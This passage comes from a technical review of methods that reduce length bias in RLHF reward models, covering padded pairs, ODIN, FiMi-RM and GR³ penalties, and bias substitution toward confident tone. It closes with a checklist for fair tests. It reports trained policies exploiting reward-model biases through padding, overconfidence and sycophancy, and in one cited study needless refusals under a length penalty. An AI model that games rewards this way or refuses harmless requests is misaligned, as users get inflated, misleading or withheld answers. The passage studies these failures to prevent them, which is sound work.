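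| Linear penalty | Gemma2-9B, DPO | tokens | – | 267 | 250 | LC 57.35 → 57.78 |
| ODIN | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | probably characters | 2,061 | 2,048 | 1,026 | LC 18.97 → 12.19 |
| ODIN | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | tokens | – | 254 | 244 | LC 58.56 → 58.91 |
| ODIN | Gemma2-9B, DPO | tokens | – | 267 | 214 | LC 57.35 → 57.96 |
| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | tokens | – | 254 | 174 | LC 58.56 → 62.17 |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma2-9B, DPO | tokens | – | 267 | 189 | LC 57.35 → 59.47 |
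| GR³ | Qwen3-4B, GRPO, AlpacaEval | tokens | 737 | 1,993 | 859 | LC 33.9 → 44.1 |
| GR³ | Qwen3-8B, GRPO, AlpacaEval | tokens | 778 | 1,670 | 765 | LC 53.5 → 55.8 |
| GR³ | Qwen3-4B, GRPO, Arena-Hard | tokens | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 | AH 85.8 → 85.9 |
| GR³ | Qwen3-8B, GRPO, Arena-Hard | tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 | AH 90.6 → 92.8 |

### Edited pairs

The closest evidence on how padded pairs affect a trained policy comes from a run by Kim and colleagues, although their edited pairs match responses in length and never compare a response with its own padded copy. The policy's responses were 45% shorter on average with the edited-pair reward model than with the ordinary one.

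But the supervised model that PPO started from already averaged 2,061, slightly more than the 2,048 after ordinary PPO. PPO had not inflated length, so the formula for the share removed gives a meaningless −72. Supervised fine-tuning on chatbot conversations had already raised the average from 1,385 to 2,061. This run therefore shows that a changed reward can make a wordy model much briefer, but not that it would stop a policy's responses from growing longer.

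Kim and colleagues give the unit as tokens in one place and words in another, but characters fit better. Their supervised training cut sequences off at 512 tokens, so an average response of 2,061 tokens would be odd. At the 4.3 characters per token typical of the Qwen2.5 results above, 2,061 characters come to about 480 tokens. If the evaluation also stopped at 512 tokens, the starting model and the ordinary PPO policy were both close to the limit, and the cutoff could have hidden growth in length under the ordinary reward.

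It is also unclear why the policy's responses got shorter. A reward model that ignores length does not reward a policy for halving its responses, and the retrained reward models looked neutral, with length-controlled accuracy near 50%. They may have favoured some other feature that was more common in the policy's shorter responses. The within-prompt correlation between score and length on the policy's own responses would help to show whether they did.

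The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, from 18.97% to 37.18%, but the plain win rate rose only from 28.45% to 32.55%. About 14 of the 18 points gained came from the length correction, which took 9.5 points off the ordinary policy and added 4.6 to the one with shorter responses. The result is still good, since responses became shorter and won slightly more often.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with two newer models in place of Llama 2. Each cell gives the plain win rate, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

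| Reference model | Before PPO | Ordinary reward | Edited pairs | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.71%, 16.97% | 28.45%, 18.97% | 32.55%, 37.18% | 11.34%, 12.19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.90%, 1.72% | 3.36%, 1.97% | 4.43%, 6.16% | 0.79%, 0.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.85%, 4.81% | 8.36%, 7.08% | 9.34%, 12.53% | 1.65%, 2.09% |

The edited pairs lead in every comparison, but against the Llama 3 models their lead in plain win rate is only one percentage point, or about eight prompts out of 805. The paper calls these models both the reference and the judge. The sharp drop in win rates suggests that they at least wrote the opposing answers. If they also judged, fairly small models decided every result in the table.

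Ordinary PPO raised the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 by only two points, to 18.97%. That gain is within the noise, since the starting model's win rate ranged from 13.42% to 21.07% over three runs. The edited pairs' better result is therefore an improvement over a weak baseline.

Kim and colleagues also made a labelling mistake. They trained policies with two edited-pair reward models, one retrained from the baseline and one built directly on the base language model. They attribute the 37.18% to the first in their main results, but to the second in their run-by-run results. The run-by-run version is probably right, because it matches the lengths in the Llama 3 tests. The mistake matters little because the other policy had similar results, with an average length of 1,072 and a score of 36.06%.

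### ODIN and FiMi-RM

The ODIN policy gave the shortest responses in Kim and colleagues' comparison, at 1,026, but its plain win rate of 11.34% was less than half that of the model it started from. The low win rate may be the result of a bad training run, and the settings give some reason to suspect this.

The comparison is poor evidence against ODIN, because the ODIN policy was trained with a different PPO implementation and different settings from the others. The maximum response length is 128 tokens in the paper's text but 1,024 in its table of settings, and the learning rate is 5×10⁻⁶ in the text but 5×10⁻⁷ in the table. If the limit was 128 tokens, the reward model would have scored only the first half of a typical final response, since 1,026 characters are about 240 tokens.

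ODIN did better in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, where all the policies shared the same settings. With DPO, ODIN shortened responses by 4% on Qwen2.5 and 20% on Gemma2, and quality rose very slightly. FiMi-RM, which fits a curve to the length bias, shortened responses by about 30% on both models and raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.6 points on Qwen2.5 and 2.1 points on Gemma2.

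The paper's DPO runs used the reward models only to relabel 8,000 human preference pairs. Its other test, best-of-N selection with N = 8, used the reward models' scores directly. Each table cell gives average tokens and length-controlled win rate.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 148, 68.25% | 179, 62.91% |
| Linear penalty | 144, 69.22% | 158, 62.69% |
| ODIN | 115, 71.38% | 168, 63.46% |
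| FiMi-RM | 125, 72.59% | 123, 66.68% |

Best-of-N can only select from responses the starting model already generates, so these differences are smaller in tokens than DPO's. They result directly from the reward model's selections, without a training algorithm.

The ranking of methods by response length can depend on whether length is measured in tokens or characters. On Gemma2, the best-of-N responses under the linear penalty were shorter than ODIN's in tokens (158 against 168) but longer in characters (712 against 684).

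The paper's results tables don't give the starting model's response length, so L₀ is unknown. The starting model also wrote the reference answers, and correcting for length lowered the win rate against them in all 16 combinations of reward, model and algorithm. If the judge favours longer answers, as judges usually do, even the FiMi-RM policies were probably still writing longer responses than the starting model.

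Two other benchmarks give some support to the quality gains. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the DPO policy trained with FiMi-RM averaged 4.82 for Qwen2.5 and 3.99 for Gemma2, compared with 4.44 and 3.53 with the ordinary reward. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, it gained 1.6 points with each model, but that is about nine of some 540 prompts and could be chance.

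### Matching and linear penalties

Singhal and colleagues tested length matching and a linear penalty in the same PPO set-up, so theirs is the only direct comparison of the two in the table. Both methods produced a trained policy on only one dataset, RLCD. There the penalty cut the average response from 94 tokens to 72, removing 63% of the growth in length, and length matching cut it to 82, removing 34%. Both policies won 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. The starting model won 37%, so each kept roughly half of PPO's gain in quality.

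On WebGPT, neither remedy worked. The penalty run failed to raise the reward. The reward model trained on balanced pairs was barely better than chance, and there is no policy result for it. On Stack, the penalty failed again, but balancing gave the best result of the study. The policy averaged 148 tokens, 27% below its starting length, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. Any length bias in the judges would have counted against this policy, so the win is more convincing than most.

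The reward model used to train that policy was less accurate on held-out pairs than the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on skewed pairs is evidently a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy.

On RLCD, the correlation between score and length was also a poor guide to how long the trained policy's responses would be. Adding random pairs lowered the correlation much more than balancing did, yet responses grew to 112 tokens, longer than with the ordinary reward, while balancing made them shorter. Singhal and colleagues did find the expected pattern in a separate run with a reward model for harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen responses.

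They also tried changes that are neither matching nor penalties. Each cell gives average tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards rescaled to a standard spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Overlong responses left out of PPO updates | 127, 48% | training failed | training failed |
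| Reward model trained on low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed 78% of the growth in length with almost no loss of quality and without new data. On Stack, most of the lengths are uninformative because Singhal and colleagues cut off responses at 256 tokens in the evaluation. An average of 257 means that nearly every response hit the limit, and the policies averaging 244 to 256 were close to it. The ordinary reward might have produced much longer responses without the limit.

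In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, DPO training with the linear penalty ran without trouble. The penalty shortened responses by 11% on Qwen2.5 and 6% on Gemma2 and left quality about the same. A larger coefficient might have shortened them more. DPO is also a gentler test of the penalty, which could only change the labels on fixed pairs and could not stop training from converging.

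### The multiplicative penalty

GR³ has the clearest results on length inflation. Li and colleagues report response length before training, after training with the ordinary reward, and after training with GR³, and the ordinary reward made responses much longer. On Arena-Hard, GR³ removed 81% of that increase for the 4B model and 99% for the 8B model. On AlpacaEval, it removed 90% and 101%. The last figure exceeds 100% because the 8B model's responses ended up slightly shorter than before training.

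Ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may therefore have come from the judge favoring longer responses, though the two benchmarks also use different prompts. With GR³, the model reached 85.9 on Arena-Hard, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 44.1%.

These results are surprising because the penalty is so weak. Li and colleagues set α to 0.00133 for chat, compared with 0.33 for maths. With the chat value, a response of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%, a difference of about 0.0013 when the reward is near 1.

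The reward calculation may explain how such a small difference could work. *Padded Response Pairs as a Remedy for Length Bias in Reward Models* subtracts a reference answer's score from the reward model's score for the response, then uses a sigmoid to map the result to between 0 and 1. Once the policy's responses easily beat the reference, their rewards bunch together near 1. Leads of 6 and 7 points become 0.9975 and 0.9991, only 0.0016 apart. In that range, doubling the length lowers the reward by nearly as much as another point of raw score raises it, and GRPO magnifies small differences within a group.

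This explanation is a guess, but it fits the training curves. Response length grew throughout training under ordinary GRPO, while under GR³ it grew at first and then fell once the reward had levelled off. The measured length therefore depends on when training stops, and stopping at the peak length would make the same penalty look weaker.

A variant that penalized length only when the reward passed a threshold did worse. At every threshold Li and colleagues tried, responses became shorter than the starting policy's usual length and the reward stayed below ordinary GRPO's.

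They also used GR³ on tasks where a program checks the answers, so there is no reward model to repair. On MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, a 7B reasoning model averaged 3,994 tokens before training, 5,006 after ordinary GRPO and 1,764 after GR³. Its accuracy was 92.1% both before training and after GRPO, and 94.0% after GR³.

### Which comparisons are fair

Results from the same study are comparable when the policies share a starting model, a training algorithm and a token limit. FiMi-RM can fairly be compared with ODIN and the linear penalty, as can balancing with the penalty on RLCD. Comparing edited pairs with ODIN is unfair because the PPO settings differ.

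Comparisons between studies are much weaker. The 45% reduction with edited pairs shortened responses that had not grown, whereas the 50% reduction with GR³ on Arena-Hard reversed a doubling in length. The win rates aren't comparable either, because one study measured them against Llama 2 and another against the policies' own starting model.

The training algorithm also affects how much responses lengthen. Singhal and colleagues ran DPO from the same starting models, with no remedy. Responses grew to 164 tokens on WebGPT, compared with 230 under PPO, and to 68 on RLCD, compared with 94. A remedy tested with DPO therefore has less growth to remove than one tested with PPO.

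The edited-pair study and the FiMi-RM study both tested ODIN, but it halved response length and badly damaged quality in one, while it shortened responses slightly and preserved quality in the other. Because these results differ so much, we can't use ODIN as a common baseline to judge whether edited pairs would beat FiMi-RM.

Two of the other data remedies were also used to train policies. Liu and colleagues, who shuffled responses between prompts, reported that the length-controlled win rate of a DPO policy rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, but a win rate doesn't measure how long the responses were. Cai and colleagues used their length-limit prompts with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the added examples, so the policy could learn to obey length limits without any reward model losing its bias.

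None of these studies tests padding, matching and a penalty side by side. A fair test would start every policy from the same model, use the same natural pairs and the same algorithm, and set a token limit high enough that few responses reach it. It would also run each remedy at several strengths, because a larger α or a bigger share of padded pairs can make responses almost as short as the developer likes. It could then compare response quality at the same average length.

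## What else changes when length stops paying

Reward models score responses higher for many features besides quality, including length. When a developer removes the reward for length, the policy may rely more on another of these features, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and their clearest example comes from a length penalty.

### A penalty that made answers shorter and less accurate

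The experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the Skywork reward model. These were the same short runs that showed little length inflation. Some used the plain reward, and others subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. The trained policies then answered multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and open-ended general knowledge questions (TriviaQA). On TriviaQA, each policy also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

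| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers that became wrong after the user pushed back | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

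Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the 8-point penalty successful.

The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Of the 19 extra points, 4 come from higher confidence and 15 from lower accuracy.

There is only indirect evidence that the policy moved towards confident responses because the reward model favored them. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether confident responses scored higher in these runs. They rely on earlier findings that reward models score an answer higher when it states higher confidence, and score hedged answers too low. Fein and colleagues tested this reward model by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. The confidence level it scored highest correlated at 0.35 with whether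 it could pick out the right answer, the best result among the five models they tested. So the reward model was far from perfect on confidence, but it wasn't an extreme case. The penalty may also have damaged free-form answering in some other way.

The strength of the penalty also matters. The 4-point penalty brought responses back to about their starting length, with changes in accuracy and confidence small enough to be noise. The clear damage came at 8 points, which pushed responses 11% below their starting length. Even then, the four runs varied widely, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment therefore gives more reason to avoid shortening responses below their starting length than to avoid reversing their growth.

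Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a similar fixed length penalty in PPO to three larger models. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was needless refusals. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals through examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

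A benchmark such as RewardBench scores a fixed set of responses, but a trained policy writes its own. In theory, the best policy under a reward R and a KL penalty of strength β writes response y with probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of y) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

The result depends on the starting model as well as the reward, and a fixed test set contains no information about the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues formalize this argument in a proof.

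Suppose each response has three features: length, confident tone and real quality. The reward model gives one point per unit of each feature, and the remedy removes the credit for length. The remedy looks perfect in the test data because the three features are unrelated there. Now suppose we apply it to four starting models that differ only in how these features correlate in their own writing. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for every feature, removing the credit lowers average length by 1 and changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length.

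| Starting model | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but also more confident |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The second and third columns give correlations. In the original proof, the untargeted feature falls in cases B and C. The signs here are reversed to match the GRPO runs. This doesn't affect the argument because Lamparth and colleagues count a shift in either direction.

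The reward model, the remedy and the test data are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding a perfect quality rating for every test response wouldn't distinguish the cases, because those ratings would also be identical.

The proof shows that test scores can fail but doesn't show how often this happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues on ten reward models of varying accuracy, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance under PPO. A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to screen reward models at first, but its scores are weak evidence that a remedy works.

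Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a remedy halves every score, accuracy stays the same, but training a policy with the same β has the effect of doubling the KL penalty. Its responses may then lengthen less only because the policy has changed less. This could happen with padded pairs, since ties pull scores together. The effect matters more for PPO than for GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

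To tell the four outcomes apart, a developer has to train one policy with the ordinary reward and another with the remedy, then compare them on quality and on the other features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The guarantee covers only the features the developer measures, and it requires a good measure of quality, since using MMLU in the GRPO runs would have given the wrong answer.

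A developer can approximate this with less compute by sampling responses from the starting model, weighting each by exp(R/β), and comparing the weighted averages under the old and new rewards. The approximation becomes unreliable when training leads the policy to write responses that the starting model rarely writes.

### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. This calibration cut the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 without reducing the average within-prompt correlation. The table gives each reward model's within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of the responses the calibrated model picked from 64 candidates, against the uncalibrated model's picks.

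| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Win rate | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 | +0.074 |

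On AlpacaEval, all four newer models ended up favouring shorter responses to the same prompt, though three had favoured longer ones before. On maths problems, they ended up favouring longer ones. A likely reason is that the curve pools prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the curve is too steep, and subtracting it overcorrects within each prompt. In maths, harder problems probably have longer answers and lower scores, which would tilt the curve the other way.

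The harm was small. Two reward models picked slightly worse responses on AlpacaEval and two picked slightly better ones. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. The within-prompt correlation was a poor predictor of quality, since Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short responses and the best win rate of the five.

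Lamparth and colleagues removed a length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B, using the method that Fein and colleagues introduced. The model's within-prompt correlation between length and reward moved from −0.061 almost to zero, but its win rate was only 46.2%, so some of its original mild preference for shorter answers may have been justified.

### What thirty published remedies report

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, including calibration and the length direction, which Lamparth and colleagues retested themselves, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that the trained policies improved but gave too little information about what else had changed. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the remedy's effect on a policy's quality.

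The twelve include Kim and colleagues' edited pairs, Liu and colleagues' shuffled responses, and Crome. Crome is one of the few remedies with a measured side effect. Best-of-N selection chose refusals to harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often with Crome than with the ordinary reward model.

The finding shows a gap in the evidence, not that these remedies fail. The standard is also hard to meet, because there is always another unmeasured feature. But none of the reviewed work measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO runs.

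### How much carries over to padded pairs

The experiments above tested penalties and corrections applied to finished reward models. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a policy trained with padded pairs, so the rest of this section relies on argument.

The calibration failure should mostly not carry over to padded pairs, because it came from pooling responses to different prompts, and a padded pair compares two responses to the same prompt.

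The penalty result carries over in part. A penalty applies to every token, so it discourages "I'm not certain, but" as much as "I hope this helps". A clean tied pair removes only the reward for filler and leaves hedges and useful detail alone. Strict labels are closer to a penalty, because they can push the reward for length below zero. One study suggests that a reward for brevity could also increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and it vanished when the models gave a separate one-word verdict.

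Substitution can still happen in two ways even with perfect ties. The first, shown in the table of four starting models, occurs when a policy's padded answers also tend to be its hedged ones. Removing the reward for padding will then make hedges rarer too.

The second change arises because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group. Suppose filler produces a spread of 0.4 in a group's scores and confident tone, unrelated to filler, produces 0.3. The total spread is 0.5 (the square root of 0.16 + 0.09), so confident tone has a scaled effect of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Once filler no longer affects scores, the spread falls to 0.3 and the scaled effect of confident tone rises to 1.0. The reward model is no more biased towards confident tone than before, but training now pushes the policy towards it harder. Any remedy that removes a source of score differences will strengthen the push towards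 whatever else the reward model favours, including real quality.

### Penalizing phrases instead of ignoring length

Padded pairs also carry a risk that penalties don't. A reward model can score both responses in a pair equally without ignoring length, because a tie only requires the padding's total effect on the score to be zero.

In the length-only toy model, the natural pairs give a weight of w = 0.27 per 100 tokens. Suppose the model also has a weight f per 100 tokens of stock filler, which appears only in the padded copies. The ties then require w + f = 0. The model can satisfy this with w = 0.27 and f = −0.27, which fits the natural pairs as well as before. Stock filler now adds nothing to the reward, but any other padding still adds 0.27 per 100 tokens. A policy trained against this model would drop "I hope this helps" and restate its answer instead.

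A developer can detect this with three edits to responses that weren't used in training:

| Edit | Change in score if the model ignores length | Change if it only penalizes stock filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 tokens of stock filler | 0 | 0 |
| Add 100 tokens of unfamiliar filler | 0 | +0.27 |
| Replace 100 tokens of unfamiliar filler with stock filler | 0 | −0.27 |

A developer would naturally try the first edit, but it doesn't distinguish the two models. The third keeps the length fixed, so any change in score must come from the wording.

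This shortcut also lowers the scores of good responses. If "please note that" appears mostly in padding, the reward model may penalize "Please note that you shouldn't mix bleach and ammonia". Varying the filler makes the shortcut harder to learn, as does taking padding from the policy's own answers.

### Marking down useful detail and doubt

The other risk is that training on padded pairs lowers the scores of text that readers need. This can happen when the edits that create the pairs are faulty. It can also happen with caveats, because a reward model that learns to give no credit for "results may vary" may also score a real warning lower. The problem is worst for hedges, which reward models already score too low.

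Fein and colleagues reduced that existing bias by building an uncertainty direction from answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure" and removing it from the reward models, as they did for length. Afterwards, a reward model still scored the direct version of an answer above the hedged one when it could pick out the right answer, but scored the hedged version higher when it couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A developer could apply this method after training on padded pairs if the hedging test below shows a problem.

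Useful detail is harder to protect because the amount readers want depends on the question. Bu and colleagues contrast a request for an explanation suited to a five-year-old, where people tend to prefer a longer answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy. In posts from four Reddit communities, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, they also found that the correlation between human ratings and length varied. An ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all four, while ODIN relied on it much less. Their own reward model, which adjusts the weight on length according to the prompt, matched the human pattern more closely.

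They then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each one with the policy trained on the ordinary reward. That policy's responses averaged 261 tokens, up from 198 for the starting model.

| Reward model | Tokens | All prompts: won, lost | Longer answer had won | Shorter answer had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pairs | 125 | 25%, 45% | 20%, 56% | 30%, 34% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28%, 31% | 26%, 40% | 30%, 22% |
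| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 37%, 28% | 40%, 30% | 34%, 26% |

Balancing overcorrected, pushing responses well below their starting length. The policy lost mostly on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. ODIN also lost on those prompts but won on the others.

Bu and colleagues call the two groups of prompts length-sensitive and length-neutral, but they sorted them by which response had won. A question whose longer answer was better therefore counts as length-sensitive even if a short answer would have been enough. The percentages also look like results from 50 prompts per group. If so, the prompt-weighted model's lead of 37 to 28 could easily be due to chance, while the balanced model's deficit of 25 to 45 probably isn't.

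Tied padded pairs should avoid this kind of overcorrection because they still let the reward model reward useful length. But whether a sentence is padding depends on the prompt. A second example may be filler for an adult but the most useful part of the answer for a child, so checks on the edits should take the prompt into account.

### A checklist for a fair test

Most of the policy steps come from Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations, and the reward model tests are specific to padding. The policy steps assume that all the policies being compared have the same training settings and the same high token limit.

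1. Measure the change in score per 100 added tokens for familiar filler, unfamiliar filler and the policy's own padding. Do this separately for factual questions, explanations and maths.
2. Swap unfamiliar filler for familiar filler of the same length and check that the score stays put.
3. Check accuracy on natural pairs where the longer answer is clearly better, as well as on pairs where the shorter one is.
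4. Check that hedging lowers the score of correct answers only slightly and raises the score of wrong ones.
5. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the remedy.
6. Train policies with and without the remedy from at least two starting models of different families, with several runs each. Four runs per setting left wide intervals in the GRPO study.
7. Try several strengths, such as different shares of padded pairs. If a weaker version improves quality where the full one lowers it, the full one was too strong. If no version improves it, the remedy is probably removing something useful.
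8. Measure the policies' own responses for length, stated confidence, sycophancy, refusals and formatting.
9. Judge quality with questions that have checkable free-form answers and with judges who had no part in labelling the training data. Sort prompts by how much detail they need before looking at any responses.
10. Limit the claim to the features measured. "No substitution in confidence, sycophancy or refusals" is a claim that a test can support, and "no substitution" is not.
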